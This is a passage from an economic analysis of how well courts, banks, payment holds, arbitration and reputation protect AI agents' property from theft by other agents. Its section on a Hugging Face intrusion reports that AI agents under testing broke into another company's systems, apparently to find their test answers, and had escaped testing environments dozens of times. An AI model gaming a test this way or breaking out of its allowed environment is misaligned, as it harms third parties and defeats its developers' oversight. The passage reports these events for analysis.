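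Some people have managed to trade even when one side could rob the other. Leeson's *Anarchy Unbound* gives the example of 19th-century Angola, where middlemen travelled inland to collect goods for export and were often strong enough to seize them. The producers kept nothing in stock, so the middlemen found nothing worth stealing. Instead, they paid in advance and came back later for the goods. Because they were owed goods, they had a reason to keep the producers alive and well. An AI agent that sells reports could do the same by preparing each one only after the customer pays. It would have no finished reports to steal, although a thief could still try to take its wallet or computing power.

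### Where weak enforcement is deliberate

Some governments don't want foreign victims to succeed. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens, but they usually offer to prosecute them at home. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, and its authorities have rarely prosecuted hackers who attack only foreign targets. An English judgment against such a hacker is mainly useful if the hacker travels or keeps money abroad.

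North Korea is a more extreme case because the state benefits from the thefts. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance. According to Radar Digital's *Binance restores 95% after US$ 6.3 billion hack* (2026), the FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies involvement. A government that sends its own hackers to steal money will not return it because of a treaty. Against such a government, the anarchy assumption is nearly accurate for the person route.

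Businesses can also choose countries whose authorities are unlikely to act against them. In October 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned the crypto exchange Huobi, by then called HTX, about its advertising to British consumers. *HTX Exited the U.K. After Settling the FCA's Case* (2026) reports that HTX kept advertising and, according to the regulator, repeatedly failed to engage. The FCA sued in October 2025. A year later, the FCA (2026) announced that HTX had promised the High Court not to knowingly promote its services unlawfully in Britain. HTX admitted no wrongdoing and says it had already arranged to leave the country.

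The regulator did get results, but they came three years after the warning and covered only advertising. A private victim has less money and fewer powers. An agent's principal can make enforcement harder still by putting the company in one country, the server in another and the wallet at an exchange in a third. The victim then has to persuade an authority in each country, and a single refusal is enough to block enforcement.

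### Firms that reach further than courts

A company with customers in many countries can often act where a court can't. After the Binance theft, Tether froze about $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Neither company needed to know which country the hackers were in. The hackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them.

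Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, reports Binance's early estimate that just under half of the stolen assets had been frozen. US authorities had frozen more than $2.7 billion by 12 November, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*. That is about 42 per cent of the total, compared with less than 4 per cent two months after the Bybit theft. Binance promised to cover all losses and used its own money to replace most of what was missing, so its customers can be repaid even if nothing is recovered from the hackers.

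If the asset route worked 42 per cent of the time and the person route only 4 per cent, the protected share would be 0.40. That is slightly higher than in the original example, where the victim faced none of these foreign obstacles. Like the earlier estimates, this one assumes that all frozen money is returned. The share could also fall if thieves learn to avoid stablecoins.

Exchanges, card networks and cloud companies have a similar reach. They often obey American authorities even when based elsewhere, because they need dollars, American customers or American technology. Binance agreed in 2023 to pay more than $4 billion for breaking US laws on money laundering and sanctions. A victim's protection may therefore depend on whether one of these companies, or a government it listens to, takes an interest in the case. A theft of $6 billion gets their attention within the hour, but a company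 in Leeds that has lost £400,000 may have to wait for a court order.

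## When agents act faster than the law

Even if the company in Leeds gets its court order, the tokens may be gone by then. An agent can take them, swap them and send them to a new wallet within a minute.

### How long each step takes

Intermediaries usually act faster than courts, but they can still be slow. Tether froze tokens from the Binance theft in 37 minutes, while Anthropic spent ten days mapping the hacking operation it detected in September 2025.

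Judges can act quickly once a victim reaches them. An English judge can grant a freezing order on the day the victim asks for it. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, though it normally expires within 14 days. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the victim traces the property and hires lawyers. Fetch.ai got its English orders 39 days after the hack, and LCX waited almost five months for its freezing order in New York. Amazon knew whom to sue but still waited four months for an injunction against Perplexity, and the injunction never took effect.

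Judgments take longer. Small claims that reached trial in England and Wales in early 2025 had taken about 50 weeks on average, and larger claims about 75 weeks. In the US federal courts, the median civil case that goes to trial takes nearly three years. Most claims settle or end early, and a claimant can win sooner if the defendant never appears. The regulator won its case against Ooki DAO this way in under nine months.

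| Step | Time | Transfers by an agent that makes one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Tether's freeze after the Binance theft | 37 minutes | 37 |
| Anthropic's investigation | 10 days | 14,400 |
| Fetch.ai's interim orders | 39 days | About 56,000 |
| Trial of a larger claim in England | 75 weeks | About 756,000 |
| Civil trial in a US federal court | About 3 years | About 1.6 million |

A thief needs only the first few of those transfers. Suppose half of the stolen money still within reach disappears each day. A freeze after 37 minutes would catch 98 per cent of it, and a freeze after ten days would catch a tenth of one per cent. At that rate, getting an interim order in 20 days instead of 39 would recover almost nothing extra. Faster trials would help victims who are waiting for compensation but would rarely save what was stolen.

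### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it, apparently to find the answers to their test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's own systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. It later corrected the length of the attack to about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its systems.

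California's attorney general says there were about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613 actions. On the busiest day the agents carried out 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was running the agents. It also told law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Willison (2026) recounts what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity in its own systems, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had found.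 Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly the next day, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Hugging Face ended the intrusion a week before anyone knew whom to hold liable. People found out by accident, through something like a phone call, which a criminal would have been careful to avoid.

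State officials then moved fairly quickly. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its evidence and stop such tests (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). California served a subpoena on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November, 126 days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

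The complaint accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models it tested were dangerous and did not oversee the tests properly. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while disclosing only 27 incidents to the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation, that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

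OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California is seeking court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 incidents once against each defendant would bring it to $400,000, while counting each of the 17,613 actions that way would bring it to about $88 million. The court could instead count misleading statements to the public.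 The penalties would go to the government, not to Hugging Face. None of these remedies can make the five customer datasets that the agents accessed private again.

Hugging Face could bring its own claim against OpenAI. Because OpenAI was both the user and the developer, the claim would avoid the argument over those roles that defeated Amazon's injunction. But the federal computer-misuse statute requires intentional access, and OpenAI says no human directed the attack, so negligence may be the better claim.

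Few victims of an agent will have a defendant as convenient as OpenAI, which is American, able to pay and willing to come forward. Even in this case, Hugging Face's own staff and detection systems stopped the intrusion, and the company's spending on them counts as arming.

### The Ethereum trading bots

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of automated trading programs on Ethereum. A federal judge in New York ended the resulting case on the day California sued OpenAI.

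These programs, called MEV bots, watch for pending trades and place their own orders around them. If someone is about to buy a large amount of a token, a bot can buy first and sell once the price has risen. The brothers ran a validator, which helps add transactions to the blockchain, and used it to bait the bots into losing trades.

Prosecutors charged them in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiracies to commit fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. The jury deadlocked in November 2025. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both a year later because prosecutors had not proved that the men made any "material misrepresentations". She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the trading platform Mango Markets in 2022 and whose charges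 failed in 2025 on similar reasoning.

Clarke did not decide whether the brothers had behaved morally or had committed an uncharged crime. The acquittal on the charges prosecutors brought is probably final, because the Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors can't appeal when a judge acquits after a jury deadlocks.

The prosecution failed for a reason unrelated to speed. Investigators had identified the defendants, who were in the United States, and the case would have failed on the same ground even if it had reached trial in a week. Federal fraud law turned out not to protect the bots' owners against this manoeuvre, though it might still protect them from someone who lied to them or stole their passwords. A platform could also write rules that its traders have to accept, which would give a court something to enforce.

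Crypto lawyers welcomed the ruling because they feared that prosecutors would otherwise impose their own code of conduct on validators. Many traders would add that the bots profit at other people's expense. In the production-appropriation model, the $25 million is contested output whether or not the taking was lawful, and the model predicts that bot owners will spend more on defending their bots.

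The owners may have lost another remedy because of the delay. New York allows three years for a claim of conversion, so an owner there who waited for the outcome of the criminal case would have missed the deadline by about seven months.

### Whether late punishment deters

A principal who expects to pay a penalty in three years still has a reason to behave now. In the original worked example, a penalty of $34,000 was enough to make a $10,000 taking unprofitable. If the principal pays three years later and discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the penalty has to be about $45,000. For an established company, that is a modest increase, and interest on the judgment may cover some of it. But if there is an even chance that the company will have dissolved by then, the penalty has to double to about $90,000.

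Research on people partly supports the view that delay matters little. When Daniel Nagin and Greg Pogarsky asked students in 2001 about driving after drinking, the certainty and severity of punishment affected their answers, but its speed did not. Evidence from programmes that promptly jail probationers for a few days after each violation is mixed. In a 2009 evaluation of Hawaii's programme, participants were 55 per cent less likely than other probationers to be arrested for a new crime, but a later trial of about 1,500 people in four other states found no significant reduction in arrests. None of these studies is about companies, which may plan further ahead than students or probationers.

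Even an unsuccessful prosecution may deter others. The Peraire-Buenos spent two and a half years as defendants, and Anton thanked relatives and friends who had "rearranged their lives around this case". Some people considering a similar scheme could reasonably decide that $25 million isn't worth the risk of going through that, though others could read the judgment and decide that it is.

Delay does more damage when an agent can easily repeat a theft. Suppose a principal has $50,000, and its agent steals $1,000 a day. Restitution and penalty come to $4,400 per theft, so the principal can pay for 11. The agent exceeds that number before the end of the second week, and the principal then has nothing more to lose from further thefts. If the first judgment arrives after 75 weeks, the agent will have committed about 525 thefts. A tribunal that ruled within a week could stop the agent while the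 principal could still pay for every theft.

Punishment can also change only what the principal controls. OpenAI already did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, but the prospect of a lawsuit could have made it more careful beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. OpenAI says one team had seen some of this activity in May, but the leaders handling a security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. A company that expects to pay damages for its agents' break-ins has a stronger reason to make sure such reports reach the right people.

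It is hard to tell whether liability has had this effect. OpenAI announced stricter safeguards in August, before California sued but after the attorneys general had written. It also had its reputation and its own systems to protect.

If an agent no longer has a principal, the threat of a penalty in three years would influence it only if the agent itself cared about the consequences and had something to lose.

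### Holding payments

Banks and platforms could instead slow the payment down, so that victims have time to object before it becomes final. How much this helps depends on how soon they notice. Suppose that one victim in ten never does, and that the others take τ hours on average, with the same chance of noticing in every hour. A hold of T hours then lets victims cancel this share of thefts:

h = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

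Victims who notice after the hold can still use the two ordinary routes, which together succeed about 40 per cent of the time in the worked example. With τ at 12 hours, R = 100 and m = 1, the results are:

| Hold | Thefts cancelled | Protected share s | Arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.36 | 32 |
| 1 hour | 7% | 0.40 | 30 |
| 24 hours | 78% | 0.83 | 9 |
| 72 hours | 90% | 0.90 | 5 |

The first day of a hold helps far more than the next two. These figures are hypothetical and assume that everyone who notices can cancel, but they show that a short hold can help more than most improvements to courts.

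The interest on delayed money is small. A seller who takes $10,000 a day and waits one day for it has $10,000 tied up, which at 10 per cent a year costs about 0.03 per cent of sales. Delay does more harm by preventing trades that can't wait. An agent that needs a weather forecast for the next hour can't use one delivered tomorrow. The seller could deliver at once and bear the risk of cancellation, but then dishonest buyers could take the forecast and cancel.

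A bank can delay fewer honest payments by holding only suspicious ones. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A simpler rule would hold only payments to new recipients. If those made up 90 per cent of thefts but only 5 per cent of honest payments, a 24-hour hold on them would raise the protected share to 0.78. Thieves would respond by first making small honest purchases so that their accounts no longer looked new.

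Some blockchain networks already impose delays. Withdrawing money from Arbitrum to Ethereum by the standard route takes about a week, but some firms will advance the money immediately for a fee. Those firms take on the risk that something is wrong with the withdrawal, so they have a reason to check it.

### Limits, deposits and cancelled trades

A spending limit restricts losses even when no one detects the theft. If an agent can spend at most $500 a day, a hijacker who controls it for two days gets no more than $1,000. In 2021, after a wave of kidnappings in which criminals forced people to transfer money by phone, Brazil's central bank capped night-time instant payments between individuals at 1,000 reais. Customers can ask for a higher limit, but an increase takes at least 24 hours, so a kidnapper can't get one immediately.

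Limits slow down honest principals, since someone has to approve every large purchase. They also do little against a thief who takes $500 from each of a thousand agents. Still, they are among the few measures that could help with data. A platform can't recover a copied file, but it can limit how many files an account may download in an hour, so that a thief copies fewer.

Escrow suits trades between strangers. The buyer pays a third party, which releases the money once the seller has delivered. A program can do this cheaply if delivery is easy to verify, such as when a file has to match a known fingerprint. The quality of a market report is hard for a program to verify, so the parties need someone to judge disputes. Escrow also doesn't help with break-ins, because the thief and the victim never agreed to a trade.

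A platform could deal with some of those by requiring each agent to post a deposit that the platform can seize. A $5,000 deposit would cover the $4,400 due for one taking in the earlier example, no matter how long a court took or what happened to the principal. But the requirement would also keep out honest newcomers who don't have $5,000.

The operator of a stock exchange can quickly undo automated trades, but the owners of the MEV bots had no operator to ask. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had been, without having to prove that anyone had done wrong. But a trader who lost 59 per cent got nothing back, and for some people who had bought cheaply and resold, the exchanges cancelled only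 the purchase.

### Automatic freezes and online arbitration

Automatic freezes produce the most errors. In the earlier example of a million screened payments, about 85 per cent of the frozen ones were honest. A system can tolerate these errors if each freeze is brief. A platform might freeze a payment for an hour, then release it unless the alleged victim supplies evidence and a deposit to compensate the other side if the complaint proves wrong. Similarly, a temporary restraining order in an American court expires, and the applicant normally has to provide security. The deposit would discourage agents from filing false complaints against competitors, though it would also discourage complaints from poor victims.

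Someone still has to decide the dispute, and that can be slow even online. The online tribunal that ruled against Air Canada issued its decision 15 months after Jake Moffatt booked his flight.

The procedure for domain name disputes is a better model. Everyone who registers a name ending in .com or another common suffix agrees in advance to a procedure for claims by trademark owners. The registrar locks the name within two business days of the arbitration provider's request, so the holder can't move it. The holder has 20 days to reply, and the arbitrators normally decide within 14 days of their appointment. If the trademark owner wins, the registrar transfers the name unless the holder goes to court within ten business days. The process usually takes about two months and works even if nobody knows who the holder is.

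A token issuer or trading platform could copy this arrangement, locking property in seconds and deciding the case in days. It would need the power to lock the property, which no one has over bitcoin in a thief's own wallet. Platforms for agents might also inherit a weakness of the domain system. Trademark owners choose which provider hears the case, and they win the great majority of decisions. Critics think this choice gives providers a reason to please trademark owners, although the win rate may also reflect that many domain holders never reply and many of the claims are strong.

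The fee of about $1,500 for a simple domain dispute would rule out the procedure for small thefts. Software could make decisions cheaper. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need only documents, with a human arbitrator reviewing its work. Even that review may cost too much for a disagreement over $5 of data. Without it, each side's agent would have a reason to look for arguments that fool the AI arbitrator.

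## Judging which model fits a given group of agents

Some agents trade on platforms that hold payments and demand deposits, while others deal with strangers who could empty their wallets within a minute. Anyone who uses a production-appropriation model therefore has to judge enforcement separately for each group of agents:

1. List what the agents could take from one another, such as money, tokens, computing time or data, and treat each kind separately.
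2. Name the principals, and find out which countries they are in and whether a victim could trace them.
3. Estimate the chance that an owner notices a taking (d), the chance that the asset route then works (a) and the chance that the person route does (b).
4. Compute the protected share, s = d[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)].
5. Choose a model with secure property, partial enforcement or no enforcement.

With R = 100 and m = 1, arming is 50(1 − s). If s is at least 0.9, arming is 5 or less, and a model with secure property is close enough for most purposes. If s is at most 0.1, arming is 45 or more, and the anarchy model's prediction of 50 is close enough. Between those values, the partial-enforcement formula is worth using. These cut-offs are judgement calls, and anyone who needs more precision can use the formula for all values of s.

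### Four settings

The inputs below are illustrative. Some come from recovery data and others are guesses.

| Agents | d | a | b | s | Arming | Output | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's agents on one account | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 14 | 86 | Partial enforcement, by the firm |
| Agents of identified firms, paying by bank or card | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 21 | 79 | Partial enforcement |
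| Pseudonymous agents holding tokens | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 46 | 54 | Anarchy |
| A self-hosted agent with an unknown operator | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 48 | 52 | Anarchy |

Agents that all work for one firm's total profit have no reason to take from one another, so the secure-property model fits them whatever the courts do. A contest arises if the firm rewards its agents separately, for example by scoring two purchasing agents on their own savings while they share a computing budget. No court will hear that dispute, so b is zero. The 0.8 is a guess at how often the firm can return a diverted budget before an agent spends it. If nobody at the firm is watching, s falls to zero and arming rises to 50, even inside a law-abiding company. The economist Avinash Dixit notes in *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity* (2009) that merging two parties into one firm turns the problem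 of enforcement into one of managing the people inside. A firm, unlike a court, can at least change what it rewards its agents for.

For identified firms, a is 0.4, which lies between the FBI-based rates of 23 and 58 per cent for bank transfers. The value of b comes from assuming that victims can trace 95 per cent of takers and keeping the earlier guesses about judgments and collection. If a were 23 or 58 per cent, s would be 0.48 or 0.67, so partial enforcement is the right choice either way. Card payments fit less well because the money a chargeback returns to the owner usually comes from a shop.

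The low value of a for pseudonymous agents comes from the Bybit theft, and the value of b is based on the assumption that victims can trace one taker in ten. If the tokens were stablecoins and intermediaries froze as large a share as they did after the Binance theft, s would be 0.40 and arming would be 30. Whether the anarchy model fits can therefore depend on the kind of token.

The self-hosted agent in the table steals convertible tokens, and investigators find its operator one time in fifty. The type of asset it steals matters more than its anonymity. If it stole money by bank transfer, the receiving bank could freeze the account without knowing who ran the agent, and with *a* at 0.23 the protected share would be 0.21. The formula also assumes two equal parties that both produce, so a model of producers and predators better fits an agent that only steals.

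A group's classification can change quickly, even if its agents stay the same. OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face raised b from about 0.01 to 0.6, assuming a court would hold the company liable 60 per cent of the time.

### A more decisive contest

At m = 2, a party with twice its rival's guns wins four times in five, compared with two times in three at m = 1. Contests between agents could be this decisive if a single security flaw lets the agent that finds it take nearly everything. Arming is then

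G = 2(1 − s)R/(3 − s)

For the identified firms, arming rises from 21 to 35 and output falls from 79 to 65, although the courts and banks are no worse. Bringing arming back to 21 would take a protected share of about 0.76. If contests are expected to be this decisive, the cut-off for secure property also needs to be higher, because arming is still about 10 at a protected share of 0.9.

This contest has an equilibrium even though m is above 1. An identified firm that stopped arming would keep only the 58 units that enforcement protects, less than the 65 it gets by matching its rival.

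### What the protected share leaves out

Enforcement may protect a firm's money but not its data. Suppose half of the identified firms' output consists of market reports that lose their value once a rival copies them. Firms might notice only three in ten cases of copying, and damages would be their only remedy. With d at 0.3, a at zero and b at 0.4, s is 0.12 for reports. The average s across money and reports is 0.35, and arming rises from 21 to 33.

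Even that average is too high if agents concentrate on stealing reports. Dixit points out that thieves look for unprotected property, so protecting one owner makes theft from the others more likely. This let the Sicilian Mafia charge a high price for protection, and leaving some owners unprotected showed the rest what they were paying for. If half of all wallets had a protected share of 0.9 and the other half had none, the average would be 0.45, but thieves who could tell them apart would steal only from the unprotected half and face no enforcement.

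British fraud figures are consistent with this kind of displacement. In 2025, losses from unauthorised fraud, mainly on cards, fell by 5 per cent, while losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves, rose by 19 per cent (Payment Expert, 2026). In the first half of 2026, unauthorised losses fell by 2 per cent and authorised push payment losses rose by 22 per cent, according to *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026). Criminals may have moved from stealing card details to deceiving customers, but investment scams drove much of the increase in 2025 and might have grown anyway.

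Refunds can also make s look high without deterring anyone. Phoebe Seers, of Reuters, reports that British banks returned £354.3 million of the £576.4 million that victims of push payment fraud lost in 2025, or 61 per cent. Banks fund much of this themselves, so thieves can keep the proceeds. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, argues in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that reimbursement is important but isn't stopping the fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent review disagrees, finding that losses fell by £73 million in the first year of compulsory refunds. UK Finance replies that counting scams by the date of payment gives an incomplete picture. Treating 61 per cent as a measure of deterrence would be rash while it is disputed whether fraud rose or fell.

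The refund rules also leave gaps that an agent could exploit. The consumer group Which? says banks reimbursed 89 per cent of eligible losses up to December 2025, but payments to overseas accounts and amounts above £85,000 aren't eligible. The figures from Britain's payments regulator, PSR (2026), also allow for a £100 excess on each claim. If an agent tricked 1,000 people out of £90 each, it would collect £90,000, and a bank that applied the excess would refund none of it.

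Small thefts may not be worth pursuing in court either. If a lawsuit costs $2,000 that the victim can't recover and has a 40 per cent chance of success, it is worth bringing only for losses above $5,000. An agent that never stole more than that at a time would face only the asset route. For the identified firms, s would fall from 0.58 to 0.36.

Stronger enforcement may also change how agents fight. They might spend less on breaking into accounts and more on lawyers, false complaints and companies that hide their principals. A firm's security budget could then fall while its total arming stayed the same. Defenders may also face unexpected obstacles. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests, so the company had to run an open-weight model on its own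 computers.

### Protection for profit

The calculations above treat the enforcer as neutral. *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas, 2011) studies rulers who sell protection for profit. It starts with a population in which each person is either a producer or a bandit. A producer who spends half the day guarding and half working can keep half of what they make, which is a quarter of a full day's output. People switch occupations until producers and bandits earn the same. Out of 100 people, 50 become bandits, and total output is 25 full days' worth instead of 100.

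A ruler with guards can end the banditry. One guard for every four producers is enough, so the population becomes 80 producers and 20 guards, and output rises to 40 units. But the ruler takes whatever the producers can't keep from him. Each producer and guard still gets a quarter of a day's output, and the ruler keeps the extra 15 units.

A ruler who is better than bandits at extracting output can leave producers about 40 per cent worse off than under anarchy. Competition between rulers can again use up the whole gain, returning output to 25.

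A single ruler who keeps bandits away also takes part of what his subjects produce, so counting only thefts by bandits would make their property look perfectly secure. An estimate of what agents keep should likewise subtract whatever the enforcer takes. For example, if a platform protects 90 per cent of its agents' output, each agent spends 5 on arming and produces 95. A 30 per cent commission leaves each with 66.5, compared with 50 under anarchy. The agents would be better off without the platform only if its commission exceeded about 47 per cent.

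Customers normally have some defence against a greedy protector. Skaperdas observes that people can hire guards from a company like Brinks without fearing extortion because they can sue it. Without courts, the guards could demand more than the robbers did. A platform for agents can be judged by whether the principals could sue it or take their business elsewhere if it seized their property.

A state or platform becomes a party to the contest when it can gain from the outcome. A marketplace with its own shopping agent benefits from suspending a competitor's agent. A government that may keep seized cryptocurrency, as Britain may in the £5 billion bitcoin case, gains if the victims' claims fail. Modeling such an enforcer as another player, with its own arming, is safer than counting its protection in s.

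Some societies have restrained their enforcers. The rival clans of late medieval Genoa hired an outsider, the podestà, for a year at a time and gave him too little power to help one clan defeat the others. This kept the peace for several decades. Skaperdas represents such arrangements with a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each ruler's share is fixed in advance, and the rulers fight over the rest. Raising this number has the same effect as raising s, which makes conflict less decisive.

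Companies that use a platform could copy Genoa by jointly paying an outside arbitrator for a short term. In a version of Skaperdas's model with unequal rulers, only the ruler with the largest guaranteed share has a reason to pay for such an arrangement, so the largest company might have to take the lead. Skaperdas warns that a ruler who gains power this way may later prefer a court that serves only himself.

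Customers can also threaten to leave as a group. Medieval merchant guilds boycotted rulers who mistreated their members, but they had to punish any merchant who accepted a special deal from the ruler.

### Order from reputation and exclusion

Agents may behave well even where s is close to zero if cheating would cost them enough future business. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, show how two buyers can discipline a seller without a court. Suppose each buyer pays 100 in advance, delivery costs the seller 55 per buyer, and the seller values next month's profit at 90 per cent of this month's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 55. If only that buyer stays away next month, the seller loses a profit of 45, worth about 41 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the lost profit is worth 81 today, which is more than the 55 saved, so the seller does better by delivering.

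The buyer who received the goods has to join the boycott, so both buyers need the same idea of what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast argue that an institution can supply this by judging conduct under public rules, even if it can't punish anyone. The unharmed buyer joins because staying out would suggest that the rules no longer suit it, and the other buyer would then stop boycotting too, leaving both unprotected.

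The rules have to be stable and serve everyone needed for the boycott. Others may get no protection. If three large customers could discipline the sellers on an agent marketplace by themselves, the sellers might keep cheating small customers. The model also assumes that everyone can see every delivery, and it leaves out false complaints, which may be common among agents.

Dixit says that reputation works best in a stable community where people hear about cheating and can identify the cheater. *Economic Governance 2* (Dixit 2007) models traders arranged around a circle, where news of cheating is less likely to reach people farther away. Beyond a certain size, adding traders usually shrinks the distance over which people deal honestly. A community can then be too large to rely on reputation and too small to justify the cost of a court.

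AI agents might escape this limit because software can send news to everyone at once. But false news would spread just as fast, and an agent that can buy a new identity for a few cents can abandon its record. *Private Order Under Dysfunctional Public Order* (2000) describes a similar problem among people. Reputation loses its force when traders are anonymous and can leave easily, so they have to organise private order deliberately. Skaperdas adds that a threat to stop cooperating with a cheat may not be credible, because everyone may gain by starting again once the cheat apologises.

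A paid intermediary could keep the records. In Dixit's example, a Sicilian cattle rancher and a butcher each expected the other to cheat, so they split the fee of a mafioso called Peppe, who guaranteed the deal. Suppose each trader earns 10 from an honest deal, 4 if both cheat, and 14 from cheating an honest partner. If Peppe only reports who has cheated before, and traders discount the future at 10 per cent per deal, they stay honest as long as his fee is below 5.6. Peppe also needs a reason to be honest, because he could sell one customer the chance to cheat another for up to 4. He would then lose the victim's future fees, so at the same discount rate any fee above 0.4 keeps him honest. If he expected to go out of business soon and discounted the future at 150 per cent, he would need a fee above 6. That is more than the traders' limit of 5.6, so no fee would keep everyone honest. A reputation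 service for agents therefore has to be likely to last.

Courts and reputation can also interfere with each other. Suppose an honest relationship is worth 10 a month to an agent, cheating would bring in 60 once, and the agent discounts the future at 10 per cent a month. Staying honest is worth 110 in total. After cheating, the agent could trade only under contracts that a court would enforce. If those contracts were worth 4 a month, cheating would be worth 100 in total, and the agent would stay honest. If better courts raised the contracts' value to 6 a month, cheating would be worth 120, and the agent would cheat. Masten and Prufer (2014) likewise find that courts weaken community enforcement, although each supports some kinds of trade that the other doesn't. Adding an estimate of reputation's benefits to s could therefore count some protection twice.

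Reputation is most likely to work among the agents of identified firms, which deal with one another repeatedly and can't easily change their names. A model of repeated trade may describe those agents better than a one-off contest with a higher s. Pseudonymous agents could also rely on reputation if each had to post a deposit it would lose by cheating, or if a new identity cost more than a theft would earn. A boycott can't deter a self-hosted thief that has no honest business to lose.
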